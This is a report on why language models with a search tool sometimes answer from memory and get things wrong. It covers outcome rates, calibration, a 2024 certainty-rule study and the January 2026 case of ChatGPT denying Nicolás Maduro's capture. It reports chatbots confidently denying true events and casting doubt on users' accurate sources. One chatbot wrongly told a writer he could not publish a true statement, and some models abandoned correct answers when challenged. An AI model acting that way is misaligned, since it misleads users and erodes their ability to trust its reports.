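# When language models skip a search and answer wrongly

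## What counts as a wrongly skipped search

A wrongly skipped search is a case in which a large language model could have searched for information, did not, and gave a false answer. In January 2026, for example, ChatGPT wrongly answered that the United States had not captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Most chatbots now have a search tool, which fetches text from the web or a document collection before the model replies. When the model doesn't use the tool, it answers from memory, which researchers also call closed-book answering. It can do this because large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to write new text. A model can name Lima as the capital of Peru without looking it up, for instance, because the two names appear together so often in the text it learned from.

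A model's memory goes out of date because its training data ends at a cutoff date and people keep using the model long afterward. A 2024 Google guide for developers includes an example from October of that year, when Google asked Gemini who had won the Super Bowl "this year". Without search, the model named the Kansas City Chiefs and Super Bowl LVII, which was the 2023 game. With search, it named the Chiefs again, but for Super Bowl LVIII, and gave the opponent and the score. The first answer gave the year as 2023, so an attentive user could have seen that it was out of date. If it had given only the team's name, the user could not have seen the mistake from the answer. Models also have gaps from well before the cutoff, on subjects that hardly anyone wrote about.

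In rough outline, the company running the chatbot sends the model the user's question along with a description of the search tool. The model can answer at once or write a query. If it writes a query, ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from, and the model then searches again or answers. Searching takes time and money. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation for Claude, gives a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the results.

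### Who or what makes the choice

In most current products, the model decides whether to search. Google now says that Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer. Anthropic says that Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics, creative writing and small talk. To tell whether a fact might have changed, however, the model has to rely on the same memory whose reliability is in doubt. Instructions also affect this decision. Anthropic lets developers tell Claude to search more or less readily, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found substantial differences in the conditions for starting a search across public snapshots of the standing instructions for three OpenAI models.

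A fixed rule can make the choice instead. In the system described in Google's 2024 guide, Gemini scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from fresh search results, and searched if the score reached a threshold that developers could set (0.3 by default). "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" scored 0.97 and "Write a poem about peonies" scored 0.13. A request for a toy for a two-year-old scored 0.36, high enough to trigger a search by default, although Google commented that the model could rely on its knowledge for that prompt. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler rule, in which the model is asked whether it is certain of its answer and a search runs only if it says no.

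Some products choose a model for each question before answering it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it seems to need and what the user explicitly asks for. The router affects searching only indirectly, because it leaves the search to the chosen model. To cut costs, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and Go subscribers to reasoning models in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

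SALT.agency, a search-marketing firm, thinks ChatGPT also decides whether to search at this early stage. It logged hidden labels that the ChatGPT website sends to the browser with each reply. Every reply labelled as instant search had fetched outside material, while no reply labelled "text" had, including the replies to 31% of the firm's travel prompts. This evidence is weak because only 48 of the logged replies used a search, OpenAI has not documented the labels, and the data would look the same if the labels only recorded afterwards whether a search had happened.

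### Six outcomes

However the choice is made, the model either searches or does not, then answers correctly, answers falsely, or abstains (declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No search** | Knowledge, or a lucky guess | Wrongly skipped search | Missed search, if searching would have found the answer |
| **Search** | Useful search, or a needless one if memory would have sufficed | Ordinary error after searching | Search that settled nothing |

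Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, filled in a table much like this one for several commercial products. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as they could tell. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "not enough information", and each model could use its maker's search tool. Two of the models came out very differently (for Mistral Small, nine runs failed and drop out of the count):

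| Outcome | Mistral Small (191 questions) | GPT-5 mini (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, correct | 38 | 154 |
| Searched, false | 1 | 5 |
| Searched, abstained | 0 | 24 |
| No search, correct | 42 | 11 |
| No search, false | 20 | 2 |
| No search, abstained | 90 | 4 |

Mistral Small gave 21 false answers, 20 of them after wrongly skipping a search. GPT-5 mini gave seven, five of them after searching. Those five are ordinary errors that a greater readiness to search would not have prevented. The model may have found a poor page or misread a good one, or the answer key may have been wrong, as some were.

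Mistral Small most often abstained without searching. It said nothing false in those 90 cases, so it did not wrongly skip a search, but searching might have given the user an answer. A search that the model did not make but that would have improved the outcome is called a missed search. It is hard to say how many of the 90 cases were missed searches. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 questions it did search, but nearly all of those contained a year or a word like "recent", and they may have been easier to look up. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is also unfair, because Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of an error in the test code.

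Abstention can also be the best available response. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which the models correctly declined to answer the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, so the extra material sometimes led them to answer when they should have declined. Xie and colleagues count fruitless searches on such questions as over-searching. From here on, this report uses the narrower term "needless search" for a search on a question that the model would have answered correctly from memory.

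A model can also skip a search and guess correctly. In a separate run with no search tool, the five products that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested each chose to answer between 47 and 113 of the news questions, and they got 69% to 79% of those right. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a particular day, and the size of the fall narrows the options. A model that guesses correctly has no better grounds for skipping the search than one that guesses wrongly, but an accuracy score can't distinguish a correct guess from knowledge, so it hides some bad decisions.

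Anyone who knows the true answer can identify a wrongly skipped search from a single transcript. Missed and needless searches are harder to identify because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore put every question to a model under three conditions: with no tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the model free to choose. They included the compulsory call because searching does not always help. If a search would only have turned up the same wrong answer, it counts as wrongly skipped but not as missed.

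### Three rates

Studies of this failure report similar-sounding percentages with different denominators. An invented example shows how far apart these percentages can be. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions without ever abstaining. Model A knows a lot and seldom searches, while Model B knows much less and searches most of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, with search switched off | 900 | 400 |
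| False from memory, with search switched off | 100 | 600 |
| *With search available:* | | |
| Answered without searching, correct | 850 | 60 |
| Answered without searching, false | 80 | 60 |
| Searched | 70 | 880 |
| False unsearched answers as a share of all questions | 80/1,000 = 8% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| False answers as a share of unsearched answers | 80/930 = 8.6% | 60/120 = 50% |
| Miss rate | 80/100 = 80% | 60/600 = 10% |

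Dividing these errors by the total number of questions gives an operator the error rate for the whole system. The two models have similar rates. But the rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so any model will look good on a test full of easy ones, even if it is bad at choosing when to search.

For someone reading a reply without sources, the relevant measure is the share of unsearched answers that are wrong. Such a reply is probably correct if it comes from Model A, but about as likely to be wrong as right if it comes from Model B.

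The miss rate is the percentage of the questions a model gets wrong from memory that it doesn't search on. It comes closest to measuring the decision whether to search, and Model A does very badly on it. Model A searched on only 20 of the 100 questions where it needed to, a miss rate of 80%, while Model B searched on 540 of 600, a miss rate of 10%. But a model can get a miss rate of zero by searching on everything, so the figure means little without a count of needless searches. Model A made 50 of those and Model B made 340. Whether 340 is too many depends on how bad a false answer is compared with a search.

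For Mistral Small on the news questions, the first rate is 20 out of 191, or 10.5%. The second is 20 out of 62, or 32%, which excludes abstentions because they are not answers. The outcome counts are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because they do not show what the model would have answered from memory on the questions it searched.

### Calibration

Any rule that searches when confidence is low needs the confidence to mean something. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Take 100 answers that a model gives with 90% confidence:

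- If about 90 of them are right, the model is well calibrated.
- If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

Ni and colleagues use "overconfidence" more narrowly, to mean the share of all questions on which the model says it is certain and is wrong. Under their rule of searching only when the model is uncertain, this is the first of the three rates above.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help decide when to search. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which questions to look up. To be useful, confidence also has to be lower on the questions the model gets wrong.

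*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train models to look for information, treats recognising uncertainty, deciding to search and estimating whether a search is worth making as separate decisions. Mistral Small's 90 abstentions look like cases where the model recognised its uncertainty but failed to decide to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan lean towards that reading, though they point out that a general habit of abstaining would produce the same numbers.

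### Honesty

A false answer does the same damage to a person who believes it whether or not the model searched, but a search can give that person sources to check. Anthropic attaches citations to answers that draw on a search, so a reader can open the source and catch the mistake. OpenAI's help page for users, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says only that such answers "may include citations", and it mentions no label for answers from memory. The reader of an unsearched answer has to notice that citations are missing and know that this can mean the model didn't search. Software developers can check more easily, since Google, for example, gives them a record of each search along with Gemini's reply.

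Calling this lying would be too strong, because the model is repeating what its training supports, and people often state things from memory without saying so. But when a chatbot often searches, its users have reason to assume it searched when it needed to, and an unqualified statement from memory reads the same as a checked one. A short note such as "I have not looked this up, and my information ends in August 2025" would correct that assumption. The fact would still be wrong, but the reader would know to check it, and the note requires no search. ChatGPT users can already force a search from the tools menu, but this helps only those who doubt the answer.

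## ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. Shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. The fourth was Perplexity, a search product advertised as giving "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question".

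When asked about the capture, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Wired's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It said that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that the user had been misled by sensational headlines or social media, or had mistaken sanctions and threats for military action. Perplexity also rejected the premise of the question. Claude first said that it had no record of such an event, then searched and corrected itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that Gemini did not make the mistake.

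ChatGPT soon began giving the right answer. Marcus tried it a couple of hours after Wired did and could not reproduce the error. That afternoon, a commenter on Slashdot wrote that the same question now got up-to-date replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. On 5 January the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT Wired's prompt, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center based an argument on that result in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026).

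### The training cutoff

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", given the models' training cutoffs. It gave September 2024 as the cutoff for the ChatGPT version it used, but that may be an older model's cutoff. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users in December 2025, and Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. With either cutoff, the model could not have learned about the raid in training.

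The training cutoff explains why ChatGPT's memory was out of date, but not why ChatGPT relied on it. Claude and Gemini could not have learned about the capture in training either, and they answered correctly. Free users of ChatGPT also had search. According to a February 2025 update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), the feature is available to everyone in the regions where ChatGPT operates, even without an account.

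Wired quoted Marcus, who blamed the technology itself, arguing that "pure" language models are stuck at the time of their training and cannot revise their picture of the world when something new happens. That fairly describes a model working alone, but ChatGPT with a search tool is not a pure language model. Marcus's argument does not explain why ChatGPT didn't use the tool that morning.

### What the second test shows

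The Tow Center reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the underlying model between 3 and 5 January. If the model's memory was the same on both days and only the second answer was right, the difference must have come from whether it searched. If the Slashdot comment is accurate, retraining is even less likely, because the gap between the two answers was a few hours rather than two days.

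Other things could have changed in that time. There was much more news coverage by 5 January, so a search would have found more useful results. But a chatbot normally decides whether to search before it retrieves any results, so the extra coverage alone would not have prompted a search. It could have had an effect if the product also tracks sudden interest in a topic, but companies do not disclose how such systems work.

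OpenAI could also have changed the product without retraining the model, for example by editing its standing instructions. Marcus thought the company had "apparently already patched" the problem within hours, but his only evidence was that the error had gone. The difference could equally have been chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can lead to a search on one attempt and not on the next.

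The Tow Center's diagnosis is consistent with all of these possibilities, since a patch or chance would still have worked by getting ChatGPT to search. The diagnosis would be wrong if ChatGPT had searched on 3 January and found only old pages. The published extracts from its answer don't show whether this happened, but a skipped search is more likely because Claude found the news at about the same time.

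Taken alone, the Wired and Tow Center results can't show whether ChatGPT skips the search on this question rarely or almost always. If it skips the search with a fixed probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of a failure followed by a success is *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9% whether *p* is 10% or 90%.

The two correct answers from later on 3 January help somewhat in estimating *p*, assuming that Marcus asked much the same question. The chance of one failure and then three successes is 7.3% if *p* is 10%, 6.3% if *p* is 50%, and only 0.09% if *p* is 90%. So ChatGPT probably wasn't failing nearly every time, but these results fit a failure rate of one in ten about as well as one in two. If OpenAI did patch the product that morning, the results are even less informative, because the three successes came from a different version.

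A test by Republic World, an Indian news site, is better evidence of inconsistency, though its write-up is imprecise. The site reported on 5 January that it had put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. When asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but treated the reports as speculative. It answered a question about whether the action was legal under international law by calling the event fictitious and denying that Trump was the sitting president. The other three chatbots confirmed the capture.

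News coverage probably changed little between one question and the next, but the wording changed, and later experiments show that wording has a large effect on whether models search. The training cutoff also doesn't easily explain the remark about Trump. If the model was GPT-5.2, its training data ran for seven months into Trump's second term.

### Errors in routing

The Tow Center attributes such failures to routing, its term for the automated process that decides which tools to use based on the prompt and its context. It is not clear which part of ChatGPT does this. OpenAI says that the model itself can choose whether to search in the service it sells to developers. For ChatGPT, the company's launch announcement says only that "ChatGPT will choose to search the web based on what you ask".

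Perplexity gave a more specific explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that something about the phrasing or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, which could have produced an answer from outdated data. Perplexity did not say what had looked fraudulent. Its correct answers in Republic World's test are consistent with a false alarm over one query, a patch, or chance.

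If Dwyer is right, making the model better at judging its own knowledge would not have prevented the mistake, because a filter had already set how much effort the model would spend on the question. The remedy would be to fix the filter or to require a search even for low-effort answers about current events. A user can't tell whether the model misjudged its knowledge or the filter set the effort too low, since both errors produce the same confident reply.

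It is also unclear whether Perplexity skipped the search. Its answer said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", so it may have searched and made an ordinary error by relying on results that were a few weeks old. A shortage of computing power explains why the information was stale, but not why Perplexity denied the raid outright.

### Expected behaviour or a defect

Wired advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objected that this makes users responsible for a decision they can't see or control, which is whether the chatbot searches. It argued that if a company advertises live search as the feature that keeps its chatbot's answers current, failing to use it on a straightforward question about the news is "a product defect".

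The two positions are compatible, because anyone who knows the technology could predict an error that is still a defect in what the customer was promised. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would choose when to search, which leaves room for bad choices. But Perplexity had promised real-time answers to any question, so the charge of a defect fits Perplexity better, even though the Tow Center tested ChatGPT.

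Several Slashdot commenters defended the chatbots by saying that nobody designed them to report breaking news. Another replied, and this seems right, that no one would have complained if the chatbots had said "I don't know about recent events".

### Why a denial is worse than an old answer

If someone asks who runs Venezuela and a chatbot names Maduro, the answer is out of date but does not address the raid. Users who have seen the news can conclude that the chatbot's information is old. Others are misinformed about who runs the country, but they were not going to learn of the raid from that answer.

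Wired's question, like any question about why something happened, assumed that it had. People who ask such questions are usually right about the event, and a denial pushes them to give up a true belief. ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave reasons to distrust the user's source, citing sensational headlines and misinformation. A user who accepts those reasons will be less inclined to believe the next accurate report, which could correct the mistake.

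In Perplexity's answer, the words "as of late 2025" apply only to the statement that Maduro remained president. The answer also included an undated claim that no invasion had resulted in Maduro's capture. The Tow Center was therefore too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because of those words.

The denial was also badly reasoned. Training data that ends in August 2025 contains no reports of a January 2026 raid whether or not the raid took place, so the lack of reports is not evidence either way. Because presidents are rarely captured, a model without search could reasonably have rated the event unlikely, but it had no grounds for denying that it had happened.

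*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a spring 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, contains a conversation in which ChatGPT denied at length that Maduro had been captured. ChatGPT argued that the seizure of a head of state would dominate every front page, and that no record of it existed. The lack of a record would be good evidence only after checking the latest news. When the blogger listed CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and other organisations that had reported the capture, ChatGPT suggested that the list might come from faulty search results or spoofed pages. It is unclear whether ChatGPT could search the web in that conversation, and the earlier part of the argument may have influenced its later replies.

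The blog also reprints an essay by Abe Gurko, who used ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Zohran Mamdani. Mamdani had been mayor of New York since 1 January 2026, but ChatGPT kept naming Eric Adams as the mayor. It eventually changed its answer, but when Gurko showed it his finished essay about the exchange, it repeated the error and wrote, "You cannot publish this as written." A less confident writer might have removed a true statement. Both cases predate May 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT and described it as more accurate, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

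These accounts don't establish how often a denial changes anyone's mind. The Tow Center's view is that denials risk persuading users that they have been manipulated, but it did not measure that risk. Wired, Gurko and the blogger all knew the truth and did not believe the chatbot. People who do believe it are unlikely to write about it, because they don't know that anything went wrong.

A chatbot still shouldn't accept whatever a user tells it. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, found that forged photographs of Maduro in custody were circulating after the raid, some of them made with Google's AI tools. A model that agreed with every dramatic claim would have accepted these photographs as real, along with the capture. Claude neither denied the capture nor accepted it unchecked. It correctly told Wired that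 it had no record of the event, then searched for it.

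## Asking models whether they are certain before they search

In 2024, Ni and colleagues tested five models with their rule of searching only when a model says it is uncertain. On everyday questions, each model would have skipped the search for most of the questions it got wrong. All five models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a model's certainty can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, even when its doubts are well founded.

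### The rule and the five models

The instruction told each model to answer from its internal knowledge in one or a few words, then add "certain" if it was sure or "uncertain" if it wasn't. The system kept answers marked "certain". For those marked "uncertain", it fetched a document and asked the question again with the document attached. The system decided whether to search from that word alone, and the instruction didn't tell the model that a search was possible.

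Two of the models, Vicuna and LLaMA2, were small and could be downloaded by anyone. The other three, from OpenAI, were two versions of GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT) and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The questions came from two public collections. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. HotpotQA is harder because crowd workers wrote its questions to require more than one fact.

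Ni and colleagues count both the wrong answers a model was certain about and the right answers it was uncertain about, which lead to needless searches under the rule.

Two further rates follow from their figures. Let *O* be overconfidence in their sense (certain and wrong, as a share of all questions), *U* the share of questions on which the model said "uncertain", and *A* its accuracy from memory:

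- *O* / (1 − *U*) is the share of "certain" answers that were wrong.
- *O* / (1 − *A*) is the miss rate, the share of the model's errors that would have gone unsearched.

| Questions | Model | Correct | Said "uncertain" | Certain and wrong | "Certain" answers that were wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Vicuna | 26.3% | 2.8% | 71.0% | 73% | 96% |
| | LLaMA2 | 29.9% | 16.8% | 54.9% | 66% | 78% |
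| | GPT-Instruct | 40.0% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 55% | 74% |
| | ChatGPT | 38.5% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 53% | 62% |
| | GPT-4 | 49.0% | 18.9% | 36.7% | 45% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | Vicuna | 14.5% | 5.7% | 80.1% | 85% | 94% |
| | LLaMA2 | 11.9% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 83% | 52% |
| | GPT-Instruct | 23.3% | 21.9% | 56.3% | 72% | 73% |
| | ChatGPT | 19.5% | 56.8% | 27.5% | 64% | 34% |
| | GPT-4 | 32.0% | 34.4% | 39.3% | 60% | 58% |

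Out of every 1,000 questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4 got about 490 right and 510 wrong. It said "certain" for 811 of them, and 367 (45%) of those answers were wrong. A rule that searches only when the model says it is uncertain would not have searched for any of those 367, which made up 72% of GPT-4's errors.

GPT-4 said "uncertain" on the remaining 189 questions (18.9%), and its answer was wrong on 143 of them. (The paper's text gives 18.9% as the share of cases in which GPT-4 wrongly rejected its own answer, but in the table that share is 4.6%.) So a search was usually a good idea when GPT-4 expressed doubt. Its answers were only slightly more likely to be right when it said "certain" (55%) than they were overall (49%).

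The choice of rate changes which model looks best. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 had the lowest overconfidence of the five models, mainly because it gave fewer wrong answers. ChatGPT gave more wrong answers but expressed uncertainty about a larger share of them, and its miss rate was ten points lower than GPT-4's.

Some models answered "uncertain" more often on HotpotQA, which was harder, than on Natural Questions. LLaMA2's rate rose from 17% on Natural Questions to 45% on HotpotQA. GPT-Instruct's rose only from 19% to 22%, although its accuracy fell from 40% to 23%.

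These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected answer, so correct answers worded differently could count as wrong. Some questions were also out of date. One asked who would take the throne "after the queen dies", and Natural Questions dates from 2019, three years before Elizabeth II died. A model that had learned of her death and named Prince William could have been marked wrong. Such cases are unlikely to account for most of the 71% of questions on which Vicuna was certain and wrong.

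### Prompts that urge caution

The easiest remedy for overconfidence is to tell models to be careful. One of the prompts Ni and colleagues tried included a threat: "You will be punished if the answer is not right but you say 'certain'." On Natural Questions, this prompt cut LLaMA2's overconfidence from 54.9% to 17.9% and its miss rate from 78% to 23%.

LLaMA2 achieved this largely by calling more of its answers uncertain. Their share rose from 17% to 69%, so the rule would have triggered a search on more than two-thirds of the questions. Needless searches rose from 1.6% to 10.3% of all questions. LLaMA2's accuracy when answering from memory fell from 29.9% to 22.8%, and nearly 60% of the answers it still called certain were wrong.

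The same threat had much less effect on the other models than on LLaMA2, so a developer could not have predicted its effect on them from LLaMA2's results. Overconfidence fell from 37.9% to 30.7% for ChatGPT and from 44.4% to 40.7% for GPT-Instruct. It rose slightly for Vicuna, from 71.0% to 71.7%.

Another prompt told the model, after it had answered, "I do not think your answer is right," and asked whether it was still certain. This reduced overconfidence more than any other remedy, to 1.7% for LLaMA2, but only because the models gave in to the challenge. In an example from the paper, a model correctly names Bill Russell as the player with the most NBA championships, then apologises for its mistake when challenged.

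A useful prompt should make a model doubt its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. The paper's figures for Natural Questions are detailed enough to check this. (The GPT-4 rows come from a sample of 500 questions, which were easier than the full set.)

| Model and prompt | Correct from memory | Right answers it doubted | Wrong answers it doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, ordinary prompt | 29.9% | 5% | 22% |
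| LLaMA2, threat | 22.8% | 45% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, ordinary prompt | 38.5% | 14% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, threat | 37.3% | 24% | 51% |
| ChatGPT, challenge | 38.5% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 59.2% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-4, explanation | 66.6% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-4, threat and explanation | 65.0% | 24% | 50% |

When challenged, ChatGPT abandoned a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. It stood by its answer on 11% of the questions, and 12% of those answers were right. A rule that searched when ChatGPT stood by its answer and trusted the original answer when it backed down would have done better than the opposite rule, but both would have performed poorly.

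The threat helped LLaMA2 distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between the two columns grew from 17 points to 32. Adding the threat to a request for an explanation made GPT-4 more cautious but no better at distinguishing them, since the gap stayed at 26 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider this sort of separation less useful in deployed systems than calibration. But separation matters more for a search rule. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, because none of its 90% answers are correct, but a rule that searched whenever confidence fell below 93% would search exactly when the model was wrong. The models in the 2024 test had only two words to choose from, so a developer had no threshold to adjust.

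Asking for an explanation worked best on GPT-4. On the 500 questions, its overconfidence fell from 30.0% to 20.6% and its accuracy rose by seven points. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to give a wrong answer if it has to find a reason for it. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because an explanation adds words in which the expected answer can appear. Asking for an explanation did not help LLaMA2, whose overconfidence on the full set went from 54.9% to 55.7%.

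Asking ChatGPT to write a short background document before answering HotpotQA questions helped it get more of them right, but raised its overconfidence from 27.5% to 45.9%. Ni and colleagues say this is probably because models are more confident in answers based on a document they have just written. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a related effect, in which chat models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. This is a problem for any rule that asks a model to judge what it has just said.

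### What happened when the search ran

Saying "uncertain" helps only if the search then finds something useful. Ni and colleagues tested the whole process on 500 questions from each collection, giving the model one document per search. The document came from a keyword search, from a search that matched by meaning, or from the researchers, who supplied one they knew contained the answer. The keyword search ranked a suitable document first for 26% of the Natural Questions, and the search by meaning did so for 61%.

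GPT-4 got these shares of the Natural Questions right:

| Rule | Questions searched | No documents | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 100% | – | 57.2% | 69.8% | 86.6% |
| Search if uncertain | 13.6% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| The same, with explanation | 20.8% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| The same, with threat and explanation | 33.2% | 65.0% | 63.4% | 67.6% | 76.4% |

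Compared with always searching, searching only when uncertain worked less well as the search improved. With the keyword search, which mostly returned the wrong document, this rule raised GPT-4's score slightly. With the search by meaning, it lowered the score by nearly eight points, and with the right document, by 19.

Ni and colleagues stress a more favourable comparison. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4 scored 68.8% while searching on about a fifth of the questions, only one point below its score when it always searched. But it scored 66.6% with the same prompt and no documents, so searching added only about two points. The always-search condition did not ask for explanations. Without that request, GPT-4 scored 62.2% when it searched only if uncertain, against 69.8% when it always searched.

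Searching every time made ChatGPT much less accurate when the search was bad. It answered 46.8% of the Natural Questions correctly from memory, but only 22.8% when it always received the top keyword search result. It answered 44.8% correctly when it searched only if uncertain.

A separate experiment by Ni and colleagues helps to explain the damage. They replaced the right answer in documents with "Tom". Three of the models often followed the altered document even on questions they had previously answered correctly, and they relied on documents more when they had expressed uncertainty. That reliance is desirable when the document is good, but it also means that searching only when a model expresses uncertainty gives it documents just when a bad one is most likely to mislead it.

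On HotpotQA, the rule sometimes matched or beat constant searching. Even when every search returned a suitable document, ChatGPT scored 40.6% when it always searched. Under the prompt with the threat and the explanation, it searched on 40.6% of the questions and scored 41.2%. Always searching helped less on HotpotQA because one document often can't settle a question that needs two facts. Current products can search several times before they answer, which removes much of that limitation.

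### Guess rates in late 2026

It is hard to tell whether a rule that searches when confidence is low would work better with current models, because it depends on their calibration, which developers no longer publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included one, but later releases dropped the practice.

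They also point out that models express confidence in several ways, which can conflict. A model can state it in words, as in the 2024 test, or show it by hedging or declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has published recent figures for declining from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer 3,000 questions without a search tool, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

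The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them.

The leading models differ enormously on this measure:

- GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).
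- Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%, as reported with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).
- Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at "high".

Knowing more does not make a model guess less. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the guess rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

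The habit can also change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its guess rate at 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test with different questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have since got worse.

At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing on how most tests are scored. If a test penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains when unsure, so developers have a reason to build models that guess. The net score removes that reason by subtracting a point for each wrong answer.

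### From guessing to skipped searches

The guess rate and the miss rate both measure how often a model answers from memory when it can't do so correctly. If a product searched exactly when its model would otherwise have declined to answer, the two rates would be nearly the same, and GPT-6.2 Astra would skip the search on roughly 59% of the questions like these that it needed to look up. This is a good reason to worry about models with high guess rates, since a model that guesses without a search tool may also guess when it has one.

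A model without a search tool can only guess or decline, but a model with one can look the answer up, so many guesses may turn into searches. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news test, every product was willing to answer many of the questions when it had no search tool. When GPT-5 mini had one, it answered only 13 of the 200 questions without searching, so its willingness to guess would have been a poor guide to how often it skipped a search.

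Conversely, a low guess rate can hide missed searches. A model that abstained as readily as Mistral Small did on the news questions would look good on AA-Omniscience even if it missed many useful searches in practice. Commercial models may also need a different level of confidence to skip a search than to answer a question, and only a test that gives them a search tool can show this.

A model that judged its own memory perfectly could still skip a search it needed. Suppose it learned from thousands of consistent reports that someone held an office, and that person left after the training cutoff. The model would have good reason to answer "certain", and asking it again or threatening to punish it would give it no new information about the world. To avoid this kind of error, the model has to consider whether that type of fact changes over time, however sure it is of what it remembers.

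## Obscure facts and familiar names

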